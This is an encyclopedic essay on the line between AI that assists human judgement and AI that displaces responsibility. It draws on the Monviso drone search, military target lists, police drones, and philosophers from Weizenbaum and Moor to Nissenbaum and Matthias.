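# AI that assists human judgement and AI that displaces human responsibility

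## The question and its basic terms

The distinction between AI that assists human judgement and AI that displaces human responsibility is a topic in ethics, law and military policy. It concerns software that sorts, scores or selects people or things, and the duties of the people who act on the results. Computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing about it in the 1970s.

Two cases illustrate the question. In the first, a hiker is missing in the mountains. A drone takes thousands of photographs of the slopes, and a program marks the few spots where a patch of colour might be a person or clothing. Rescuers look at those spots and decide where to search next, as they did on Monviso in the Italian Alps. In the second, a program goes through an army's camera footage, phone records and other data on the inhabitants of a district and marks certain people as probable fighters. Officers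 use the marks to choose whom to attack.

The two programs can have much in common. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, describes the computer vision in civilian products and in weapons as very similar, though the training data may differ. Many people nonetheless hold that the first program helps and the second takes over something that people must keep. A papal encyclical of 2026, for instance, rejects leaving lethal decisions to opaque processes. The question is what, if anything, makes the first program a help and the second a transfer of responsibility. Officers may check every name with care, and rescuers may rely on the marks so heavily that they never open an unmarked photograph, so the difference may depend on how people use the software rather than on what kind of software it is.

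Four terms help distinguish the cases, though they do not settle the dispute. An assistive system helps people do a task while they still make, and can explain, the decision that affects someone. A selection system picks out, ranks or scores particular people for coercion or lethal force, whether or not a human approves the result. Coercion means making someone submit by force, threat or legal power, as in arrest, detention or the recovery of an alleged debt. "Decision-support system" is a broader term for any software that gives a human decision-maker information, a score or a recommendation, and it can refer to either an assistive system or a selection system.

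### From a score to a list

Programs of both kinds commonly contain a trained classifier, which assigns each item it receives to a class such as "person" or "no person". Developers collect examples that people have labelled, such as several thousand aerial photographs with and without a person in them. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible, without anyone writing down a rule for telling the classes apart. The trained program can classify photographs that nobody has labelled.

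The classifier gives each new item a score, often between 0 and 1. A high score means, roughly, that the item resembles the examples that carried the label. The score is not necessarily the probability that the label is true, although developers can test and adjust the scores to bring them closer to that probability. To turn the scores into a list, somebody has to choose a threshold, and items that score at or above it are included. A threshold of 0.80 includes an item at 0.81 and excludes one at 0.79, even if the difference between them means little.

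The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that it flags but should not have, such as a red rock, or a farmer marked as a fighter. A false negative is a case that it should have flagged but did not. For a given classifier, raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

The number of errors on the list depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The figures below are invented, and both columns use these rates.

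| | Search for a hiker | Search for fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 10,000 pieces of photograph | 1,000,000 inhabitants |
| Items of the kind sought | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 900 |
| False negatives | 1 | 100 |
| False positives | about 100 | 9,990 |
| Share of the list that is correct | about 8% | about 8% |

If p is the share of items that are sought, r the rate at which the classifier flags them, and f the rate at which it flags other items, then the correct share of the list is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). Here this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.083. More than nine in ten entries are mistakes, even with a classifier that many buyers would call accurate, because the sought items are so rare that 90% of them is fewer than 1% of the other items.

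The arithmetic is the same for both searches, but the consequences are very different. A rescuer can look at a hundred pictures of rocks and discard them. The second list includes 9,990 people who are not fighters, and what happens to them depends on what the officers do next. Nobody can determine from data alone how many inhabitants it is acceptable to list wrongly in order to find one more fighter, so whoever sets the threshold takes a moral position, perhaps without noticing.

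### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. *Warfare* defines an in-the-loop system as one that does nothing without human engagement, such as an ordinary pistol. An on-the-loop system takes some decisions itself, but a human can always step in, as a driver can with cruise control. An out-of-the-loop system selects and engages targets with no further human intervention once somebody activates it. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area is one example, and the entry also includes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. People may be able to supervise these systems, but they cannot watch and react nearly as fast as the machines do.

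The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, which arguably puts a human on the loop, but the entry classifies the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets.

These positions are of limited use for the two cases at hand. The rescue program is in the loop, since it only marks photographs, and so is the army's program if an officer has to approve each attack. The entry places a self-aiming rifle on the loop, because a human selects the target and the weapon may determine when to shoot. With a target list, the software proposes the person and a human fires. On the usual scale, people have more control with the list than with the rifle, because nothing happens without them, yet the software does the part of the work that arguably matters more. The loop positions describe who can start or stop an action, but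 not what that person knows or how long they have to think.

### Senses of responsibility

Anyone asking whether responsibility has moved has to say which kind of responsibility they mean. The philosopher Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker argued that answerability is a distinct third kind. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses their judgement or character. People are answerable for an act when others can rightly ask them for their reasons. They are accountable for it when others can rightly blame them, sanction them or make them repair the harm.

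An everyday case shows how these senses of responsibility differ. Anna has promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment, but she does not come. If she forgot because she seldom thinks about her neighbour, the lapse reveals something about her and is attributable to her. He may well blame her too, but she has no reasons to give him, since she never weighed whether to come. If she stopped to help at a road accident, her neighbour can rightly ask why she stayed away, but her answer leaves him no ground for blame, so she is answerable without being accountable. If her son took the car without asking, her absence expresses nothing about her, but it would be fair to expect her to pay for the taxi because she gave her word.

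Similarly, an officer who signs an order to attack someone on a list of names may be accountable for the attack and still have no reason to offer for choosing that person beyond the score. It would then be hard to say the choice expressed the officer's own judgement.

Responsibility can also be forward-looking, meaning a duty that comes with a role. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who handles a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she causes her colleagues' deaths, but most people would not condemn her. If she drops it on purpose, she is morally responsible. Her position also gave her a duty to check the tubes for cracks and make sure the room was sealed, and if she neglected that duty, she may be to blame even if the tube broke by accident. The chapter applies this duty to AI developers,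 who have to think about possible harm even more carefully than other designers do because they often cannot predict what an autonomous system will do.

Role responsibilities are useful in practice only if people can carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* asks whether those who build and use a computer system know their responsibilities and can understand and fulfil them. A reviewer who is assigned to check a list but lacks both the time and the information to do so has that responsibility in name only.

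### Weizenbaum and Moor

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum knew how simple the program was. In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he recalls his shock when psychiatrists proposed that a computer system of this type might one day handle several hundred patients an hour. He had taken it for granted that a therapist must share in the patient's experience and recognise it from within.

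Weizenbaum argued that there are acts of thought only humans ought to attempt, even if computers could imitate people in every respect. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had based his case on what computers are unable to do, which Weizenbaum thought too narrow a ground. Weizenbaum's argument starts from a difference between judging and calculating. He held that the success of science had led people to equate being rational with being logical. He thought that people who do this will see a conflict between human values as a puzzle that the right method can solve, and will end up denying that values really conflict. He cited Hannah Arendt's view that Pentagon policy-makers calculated and did not judge. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Weizenbaum's book, describes the same contrast as one between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, and choosing,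 which is the product of judgement and takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

Later in the book he applied this to judges and psychiatrists. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes a passage in which he concedes that computers may sometimes reach correct decisions in such matters, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum had made a different argument four years before the book, and it bears more directly on target lists. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) contrasted two sorts of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theory, so a user who thought a result was wrong, and had ruled out a programming error, was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory. He thought the target selection systems used in Vietnam were patchworks that teams had assembled over years.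 Most of the programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. Nobody could state the rules the systems followed, or change the systems much without the risk of breaking them. Weizenbaum wrote that, as a result, "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" By contrast, when his father had told him "it is written", he could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree.

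This last claim, that responsibility had vanished, is stronger than the rest of the essay supports, since Weizenbaum also says there that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences. His account is better evidence that officials had stopped giving reasons, a failure of answerability, than that nobody could rightly be blamed. The two arguments also call for different remedies. A system that people understand would meet the objection that nobody understood the Vietnam systems, but no improvement in software would help if some decisions call for human judgement as such.

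In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) began his reply to the argument about judgement by asking whether computers decide anything at all. He separated a narrow sense of "decision", the bare selection of a course of action, from a broad one that includes finding and evaluating the options. A coin toss is a decision only in the narrow sense. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked ahead several moves, scored the resulting positions and chose among them, and Moor saw no reason to deny that this was a decision in the broad sense. He argued that the objection that people are really the ones deciding, by means of computers, confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people could make presidential decisions, but only the president has the authority to do so. Moor held that people can also delegate authority to a computer, and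 that doing so gives it control.

Moor treated how well a computer decides as an empirical question. Where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of right and wrong decisions is usually enough to judge it. Where standards are fuzzy, or the record is missing or distrusted, the computer's justifications matter more. His example was MYCIN, a program that used over 200 rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections and could show how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor therefore rejected Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily". He argued that a computer, though an outsider to human life, may be competent if it has enough information, as a visiting doctor may be. A computer could conceivably offer excellent legal justifications for a verdict, and Weizenbaum has not shown why people should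 then refuse them.

Moor went on to test three rules that sound reasonable and found a counterexample to each. The first was that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, but a computer might diagnose so much better than humans that many more patients lived. The second was that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently, but some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it justifies a small loss of competence. The third was that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, but if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people intervened, there would be a strong case for removing the override. Moor kept only the rule that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them, because people use those standards to judge everything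 else, including the computers' performance.

Moor was open to delegating decisions to computers, but he did not think that responsibility passes to them. Computers that are not persons can cause harm but are not morally or legally responsible for it. People therefore have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why, given their values, it should decide in place of a human in a particular case. He expected economic pressure to weaken this duty. He also saw that people can use computers to disguise their own decisions. A company might announce that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of employees, when the computer has only identified the 20% with the least seniority.

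Moor's reply works against the claim that a machine's grounds must always be unacceptable. It is weaker against the view that a person facing prison or death is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it, because that view concerns who decides and not only how well. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects to Moor's own prohibition. She argues that people cannot reserve the choice of values for themselves as he wanted, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, the threshold on a list of suspects ranks one kind of error above another, and the program applies that ranking to every person it scores.

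## What makes a rescue drone an assistant

Johnson argues that setting any threshold means ranking one kind of error above another. If so, this also applies to the software that Italian rescuers used on Monviso, which flagged dozens of spots, almost all of them irrelevant. The search still won praise, and its details help explain why so few people object to this use of a program that sorts and scores.

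### The search on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, an orthopaedic surgeon and experienced mountaineer from Liguria, went hiking alone on 14 September 2024 and told nobody his exact route. Family and colleagues raised the alarm two days later, when he did not appear at his practice. Two clues, his parked car and his phone's last signal, pointed to Monviso (3,841 metres) or the neighbouring Visolotto. Il Piccolo's *Ricerca senza esito del dottor Nicola Ivaldo, disperso in Val Varaita* (2024), an early local news report, lists mountain rescuers, dog teams, firefighters and police among the searchers. The teams already had helicopters and drones but found nothing. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, they covered the mountain's north and west faces in rain, wind and finally snow, and gave up on 9 October.

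The national mountain rescue corps, the CNSAS, tried again the following summer. On 29 July 2025 a helicopter set down two drone pilots high on the mountain, according to El Litoral's *Como un píxel rojo en la nieve*. In five hours their two drones took more than 2,600 high-resolution photographs of 183 hectares of rock, gullies and hanging glaciers. The software went through the photographs in one afternoon. Infobae's *Así ayuda la IA a ayudar a encontrar personas desaparecidas mediante fotos* (2026) estimates that people would have needed days for this, and ExplorersWeb estimates weeks or months, though neither explains its figure.

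The software returned dozens of suspicious spots. Rescuers reviewed them and kept three, one of which contained a red object partly under snow. Saverio Isola, one of the pilots, later said that the program could react to plastic rubbish or an unusually coloured stone. The rescuers then sent a drone back to check. El Litoral places this flight on the next day, while ExplorersWeb dates the confirmation to 31 July, and NDTV mentions delays from rain and fog. The object was Ivaldo's helmet, and his body lay in a steep gully at about 3,150 metres. He was wearing black, and the helmet was in shadow in the photograph, so a tired person looking at the two-thousandth picture might well have missed it. A helicopter brought the body down within days.

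It is hard to say how much the software contributed. The gully is on the north face, which teams had already searched in 2024, but in 2025 the rescuers also had less snow, better weather and a systematic set of photographs. The accounts do establish how the work was divided. The program proposed places to look, people chose among them, and they responded to a flag only by looking again.

### How the software finds a person

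One way to find a person in a photograph is to have a program compare each small patch with the rest of the scene and mark those whose colour is rare. On grey rock and snow, a red helmet stands out even if it takes up only a few pixels, and the program can mark it without identifying it as a helmet. The method dates back to at least 2012. Manzini and Murphy's *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023), which grew out of the search for a missing hiker, cites a colour detector from that year.

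The other way is to train a classifier on labelled aerial photographs. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes one such collection, HERIDAL, whose images come from mountain search exercises. A trained detector can find a person in dull clothing whom a colour search would miss, but it may fail on a slope that looks unlike those in its training images. Photographs of people who are really lost are scarce, so some developers train models mostly on pictures of empty background to flag whatever does not fit. Morandini explores such models in a thesis on thermal images.

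Programs can combine the methods. SARUAV, which scientists in Wrocław developed, first searches for colour anomalies and then checks whether they resemble a human being (Science in Poland, *The system SARUAV developed by Wrocław scientists will significantly shorten the search*). It also supplies the coordinates of each spot. The Italian software seems closer to the colour method, since press accounts say it looks for anomalies of colour or texture. The CNSAS had spent a year and a half improving how the software recognised colours and shapes. Rescuers could not have traced why a trained detector scored one stone higher than another, but they had little need to, because they could look at the stone.

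### Four stages of a task

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, gives engineers a more detailed way than the loop to describe who does what. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The choosing stage has a ten-step scale. At the bottom the computer offers no help, around the middle it proposes one option and carries it out if a human approves, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human.

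Here is how the Monviso search and the army's list of probable fighters look in this scheme.

| Stage | Monviso search | List of probable fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Drones photograph the slopes | Cameras and phone networks supply records |
| Analysing | Software marks odd patches | Software scores inhabitants |
| Choosing | Rescuers pick three spots | Officers pick names |
| Acting | Pilots fly back and look | Soldiers attack |

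In both cases machines do most of the work in the first two stages and people do the rest, so the degree of automation cannot explain why the cases seem so different. The difference is in the last row. On Monviso, acting on a flag meant gathering more information. If the rescuers chose the wrong spot, they went back to the start with one fewer to check, whereas an attack on a person cannot be undone.

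The choosing stage is also less purely human than it appears in the table. Rescuers picked three spots from the few dozen that the software had flagged in 2,600 photographs. By flagging only those, the software had in effect also chosen which photographs nobody would open.

Some rescue drones act with more autonomy. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* describes work by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber on a drone that merges thermal images taken along its flight path so that foliage fades and body heat shows through. A small onboard computer classifies the merged images and adapts the route, so the drone chooses where to fly next. In 17 field experiments it found 38 of 42 hidden people, and on routes fixed in advance it raised one false alert. In Axios' *Lost in the wild?*, Jan-Hendrik Ewers, who wrote his doctorate on automated search at the University of Glasgow, imagines a still more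 autonomous system that would monitor missing-person reports and launch drones before any human has acted.

Such a system would automate all four stages, though people would still have to fetch the hiker. It would be less troubling than a target list that officers approve by hand, because a false alarm would at worst waste a flight. Ewers worries instead that experimental software could complicate a rescue when lives are at stake. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to consider first how automation would affect the people working with it, and then its reliability and the consequences of its wrong decisions. They did not offer their stages as a moral ranking.

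### Three thousand photographs

A worked example shows the consequences of wrong decisions, using the same invented error rates as before. The software detects 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. A drone takes 3,000 photographs, and only one shows the hiker.

The list then contains about 30 wrong photographs and, in nine searches out of ten, the right one. The chance that a given flagged photograph is the right one is about 0.9 / (0.9 + 30), or 2.9%.

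The software is still very useful. If a rescuer needs a minute for each photograph, the whole set takes 50 hours and the flagged ones take about half an hour. The rescuers lose a tenth of their chance of finding the hiker in the photographs, assuming that a person who looked at all 3,000 would never miss him, which overstates how reliable people are. The rates are also plausible. Dozens of flags in 2,600 photographs, as on Monviso, would be between one and a few per cent.

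The rescuers might even prefer software that gives more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection to 98% and false alarms to 5%. The list grows to about 150 photographs, and less than 1% of the flags are correct. But the risk of missing the hiker falls from one in ten to one in fifty, and most rescuers would gladly spend two more hours looking at photographs for that.

Now suppose that the 3,000 items are residents of a district, and the police want one of them for a serious crime. If the program has the original rates and the police arrest everyone it flags, they will detain about 30 innocent people for a 90% chance of catching the person they want. A wrongful arrest can't be undone in a minute, and the errors are not random. A resident whose phone use the program classes as unusual may face arrest each time the police run it, whereas a stone is not harmed by being flagged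 on every flight.

If p is the chance that a flag is right, acting on it is worthwhile on average when p times the benefit of a correct action exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from a mistaken one. When p is 2.9%, the benefit must be more than about 33 times the loss. Finding the hiker must therefore be worth more than 33 minutes of the rescuers' time, which it clearly is, while catching one wanted person must be worth more than 33 wrongful arrests. Someone who believes that person is about to plant a bomb may accept this. Others would deny that the police may weigh innocent people's liberty in this way at all, and for them a better classifier would reduce the number of wrongful arrests but would not justify those that remained.

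The police could investigate the 31 people first and arrest only those against whom they found other evidence. The list would then be a set of leads, much like the spots on Monviso, though how closely it resembled them would depend on the evidence. An officer who rereads the phone records that produced the score has not tested it independently. There may also be no check that settles whether someone belongs to an armed group as clearly as looking at a red patch settles whether it is a helmet.

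### Conditions of assistance

The comparison suggests that software like this assists people without taking over their decisions when three conditions hold. People can check its output independently before anything irreversible happens, its errors do little harm, and the person it looks for can be presumed to want to be found.

Rescuers met the first condition long before they had such software. Murphy and Manzini's *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) describes "squinting", in which trained team members inspect the photographs from a wide-area survey, which can produce between 1,000 and 50,000 of them. If a squinter sees signs of a person, a ground team receives the coordinates and goes to look. The squinter's judgement, like the software's, is only a proposal, so software that replaces the squinter is used in a procedure that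 already allowed for mistakes.

The drone that classifies images on board shows how a design choice can weaken this condition. It sent only its classification results over the radio link, so a team that receives an alert has no picture to look at and must fly back or walk to the spot to check it. A team with several alerts and fading light may have to trust some of them without checking.

A program can probably count as an assistant even if its errors have serious consequences. A doctor who followed bad advice from MYCIN, the program for bacterial infections that Moor discussed, could have badly harmed a patient. Most people would still say the program assisted the doctor, because it could show its reasoning, the doctor could order tests, and the patient wanted to get well. A hasty check seems to be enough when an error would do almost no harm, but the check has to be more thorough as the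 possible harm increases.

The presumption of a shared aim is different because it does not concern errors, and it matters most when the software is right.

### When the software clears an area

A search also produces photographs that the software does not flag, and rescuers may take these to mean that the hiker is somewhere else. Murphy and Manzini note that the authorities eventually stop a search if they do not find the person, although private teams may carry on. If the software has missed the hiker, the lack of a flag can contribute to the decision to stop, and the hiker may die as a result.

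The lower the software's detection rate, the less a fruitless search reduces the chance that the hiker is in the area. Let P be the chance, before the flight, that he is there, and d the chance that the software detects him if he is. After rescuers have checked every flag and found nothing, the chance that he is there is P(1 − d) / (P(1 − d) + 1 − P). With P at 60% and d at 90%, it falls to 13%. If half the area is forest and d is really 50%, it falls only to 43%, so a coordinator who moves the teams elsewhere takes a much greater risk than the software's advertised accuracy suggests.

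There are reasons to expect d to be lower in the field than on paper. Tomasz Niedzielski, who directs the SARUAV team, told reporters that such systems work better in open terrain, and drones are of little use over dense vegetation or in poor visibility. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* separates tests on recordings that resemble the training material from tests on entirely new recordings, and reports the latter because a search drone flies over ground that was not in its training material. The thermal drone's 38 out of 42 is impressive, but the areas reported for its flights total about 6 hectares, a small fraction of the area on Monviso.

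Confirming that the software missed nothing is harder than checking what it flagged. If it missed one photograph of the missing person, rescuers who opened a tenth of the unflagged photographs at random would find it only a tenth of the time. They could do better by testing the software on the spot, for example by laying a few jackets on the slope and counting how many it flags. They could also fly again at a different hour or angle.

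People make the same mistake without software, as the first search for Ivaldo shows. Helicopters, drones and dogs covered the north face in 2024 and missed him. But a human searcher can usually explain where fog or an overhang blocked their view. A coordinator who ends a search and can only say that the program found nothing can no longer answer for a decision on which someone's life may depend. The same drone can therefore assist rescuers one day by flagging a red patch, and another day take the place of a judgement that nobody has made. This involves no coercion, so responsibility can be lost outside selection systems too.

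### People who do not want to be found

Lost people cannot consent to a search. Rescuers assume they would, and Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, agrees in Axios that nearly everyone would want the help. His exception is a victim of domestic violence who says she is going hiking but does not intend to come back. If the drone finds her and her husband learns where she is, the search could put her in danger even though the software was right and the rescuers checked its output.

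The case shows that accuracy and human review are not enough. The harm comes from what the rescuers do after they find her, so a remedy might be for them to speak to her first and tell the family only that she is safe. They would then need to presume a shared aim only until she can speak for herself.

Some lost people cannot speak for themselves. In 2021, SARUAV software helped rescuers find a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease in the Polish hills of Beskid Niski. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* reports that he had also suffered a stroke, had trouble moving, and spent more than 24 hours outdoors before the search teams reached him. The software had processed 782 photographs, which took about four hours according to Infobae. His wishes may have been impossible to establish, so the presumption in favour of rescue rests on his interests. Few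 views of autonomy would imply that the rescuers should have left him there.

The rescue drone also photographs other people on the mountain, who had no part in the aim of finding the hiker. Daniele Giordan, who heads a geological monitoring group at an Italian research institute, told reporters that whoever acquires aerial images is responsible for how they use them. William Budington of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries less if rescuers delete the private data once they have found the hiker. Without a limit like this, images taken for one search remain available for other searches, perhaps for people hiding from a government. Lawmakers face a similar difficulty when they make exceptions for missing persons, as the European Union did in its restrictions on live facial recognition by police.

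### Emergency drones over protests

Police forces have a growing number of drones acquired for emergencies. In a "drone as first responder" programme, police send a drone to the scene of an emergency call, often ahead of any officer, to see what is happening before officers arrive. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* cites a Los Angeles police count of nearly 60 California agencies with drone programmes. Chula Vista sends drones to routine emergency calls. Most of the basic policies forbid random surveillance, but they differ on what may trigger a flight and who oversees it.

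Los Angeles began its pilot drone programme in June 2025 and presented it as an emergency service that respects privacy. IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*, which relays an investigation by The Intercept, reports the software engineer John Wiseman's analysis of public flight records. Police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against immigration enforcement on 31 January 2026, and 32 times over the "No Kings" rally against the Trump administration on 28 March. At the rally, the first drone arrived at 14:00, three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to disperse, and flights continued until 21:00. Police later arrested 75 people, 74 of them only for failing to obey the order.

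Police lieutenant Matthew Jacobs replied that the department records only when a crime is occurring, and that commanders almost always request drones because of a reported crime. He said officers were looking for specific people and not recording lawful protest. He acknowledged that the department sometimes just wants to see how big a crowd is. He did not explain the hours of flying before the order.

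The records show where the drones were and when, but not what the cameras recorded, whether any software picked people out, or whether the footage led to any arrests. They do not prove that Los Angeles ran a selection system over the protests, but they do show how little would have to change for it to run one. Skydio, which makes the drones, says they can detect a person from more than 8,000 feet away and identify one from more than 2,500 feet. Mountain rescuers need a drone that can detect people. Over a crowd, the same function helps officers who say they are looking for specific people, and those people have no reason to want to be found. An error could lead to an arrest, and an officer who checks the image can confirm who someone is without learning whether they did anything wrong.

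Supporters of the programmes can reply that an injured protester also needs help, and that police can reach that person faster with a drone overhead. A February 2026 study by the Criminal Law and Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, which CalMatters summarises, found that such drones can improve response times, but found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or the overall use of force, or help solve more cases. So the case for the drones is much stronger when someone is waiting for help than when the police are looking for a suspect.

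Nothing in the drone stops an operator from switching between these uses during a flight, so the restrictions have to come from outside it. San Francisco's draft policy forbids general surveillance and the tracking of protected political activity, and limits storage of public footage to 30 days unless it is part of an open investigation. The police commission advanced the policy in October 2026 without the warrant requirement that some residents wanted. Sonoma County had used drones to look into hundreds of private yards and homes without a warrant. When it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, it went further than San Francisco, agreeing to obtain a warrant or consent before using drones for residential code inspections and to notify residents whose property it had watched from the air.

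## What it means to transfer responsibility

Handing over a task is different from shedding responsibility for it. A coordinator who calls off a search because a program found nothing relies on a machine, and so does a doctor who prescribes a drug based on an automated blood test. Few people would accuse the doctor of giving up her responsibility, although she may know no more about how the machine works than the coordinator does. A manager can even shed responsibility without handing anything over, by making a decision himself and telling his staff that the computer made it.

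### Delegation and abdication

Arthur Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, asked when it is rational to hand authority to a computer and when doing so amounts to abdication. He argued that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or machine, but cannot reasonably give up what he called "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is still doing what they authorised it to do, and to withdraw the authority if it is not.

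The doctor does not repeat every blood test, but her hospital runs samples with known values through the machine and stops using it when the readings drift. The coordinator could likewise test the software by placing jackets on the slope. On Kuflik's account, someone who never checks has abdicated even if the machine happens to work perfectly.

The rarer the errors, the more cases a supervisor has to check to find one. Suppose a program decides 5,000 cases a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A supervisor who rereads 50 cases at random has about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of finding no errors, and may conclude that the program is working well. She would have to reread about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Even then, she may not recognise an error if the program's output is her only evidence about the case. Kuflik adds that people become more fallible when they lose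 touch with the human experience on which a program is based. If nobody at a hospital can examine blood under a microscope any more, the staff will find it harder to notice when the machine is wrong.

Kuflik also took seriously a different complaint, that some tasks are unsuitable for anyone but oneself, however reliable the substitute. Examples are choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword. Oversight does not help here, since regular audits of a program would be little comfort to a friend who learns that it picked the present. People who think a person facing prison is owed a human decision see sentencing as a task of this kind, though for a weightier reason.

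### Four meanings of "transfer"

People who say that responsibility passes to a machine may mean that the machine itself becomes responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some AI systems can deserve blame. On this view, a delivery robot that pushed a pedestrian aside to save time might be at fault, as a reckless courier would be. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* raises the usual objection that blaming something is pointless if blame cannot affect it in body or mind, and no present machine can be affected in this way. The law has not made machines responsible either. A committee of the European Parliament suggested legal personhood for robots, but the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025, *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*). A blameworthy machine would also not necessarily free anyone else of responsibility.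 Someone who orders a killing is responsible for it even though another person carries it out, so a robot's guilt could add to its owner's rather than replace it.

Others mean that nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an automated car that depends on a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. The car has an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. This is different from not knowing who is responsible. If you step in chewing gum, someone is to blame for dropping it, even though you will never find out who.

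When an automated system fails, the wrong person sometimes takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A safety driver might watch an automated car steer itself for five hours and then have two seconds to react when it fails, yet the crash will look like the driver's mistake. Custers and colleagues count such cases among the failures of liability law, because the operator may be liable merely for being closest to the accident.

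Finally, people may hide their own part in a decision, which Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering. The company in Moor's example did this when it blamed its layoffs on a computer. People can also hide their part from themselves. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that when a system can harm people, its interface may create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and what they do with the system.

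When the safety driver takes the blame or the managers blame the computer, responsibility stays where it was. Other people have been misled about where it lies, and a good investigation can correct them by identifying who is responsible, which is impossible if nobody is.

### Four barriers to accountability

Investigations often fail when computers are involved. In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum attributed this to four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

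The problem of many hands is older than computers. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* lists the causes: a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to determine how much of the disaster each was responsible for. Software has the same problem, because programmers reuse one another's work and buyers adapt it further.

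Bugs become a barrier when people treat them as inevitable. All software has bugs, but saying so can make a particular mistake seem unavoidable when somebody could have found it by testing. The computer becomes a scapegoat when a clerk tells a customer that "the computer" refused her loan. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the APA, points out that an applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and complain to a supervisor if the reasons are bad, whereas the program accepts only the inputs its designers provided for. Ownership without liability occurs when companies claim full ownership rights over their software while their licences disclaim liability for the damage it does.

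Nissenbaum's remedy was strict liability, under which software producers would pay for the harm their products cause even if they had done nothing wrong, as makers of hazardous materials may have to. Goetze thinks such rules are at best part of the answer, and wants developers and users to take responsibility as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window. The parents did not break it and may not deserve blame, but they should apologise, explain and repair the damage.

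All four barriers can arise with a program that follows fixed rules. They are serious, but companies and legislators could lower them without solving any deep problem about machines.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. His definition, quoted in Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), covers machine actions where "nobody has enough control" to assume responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

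1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could know what it would do.
2. Some machines learn or act so independently that the people who design, own and operate them lack this control and knowledge.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. There is no other candidate.
5. So when such a machine does serious wrong, nobody is to blame.

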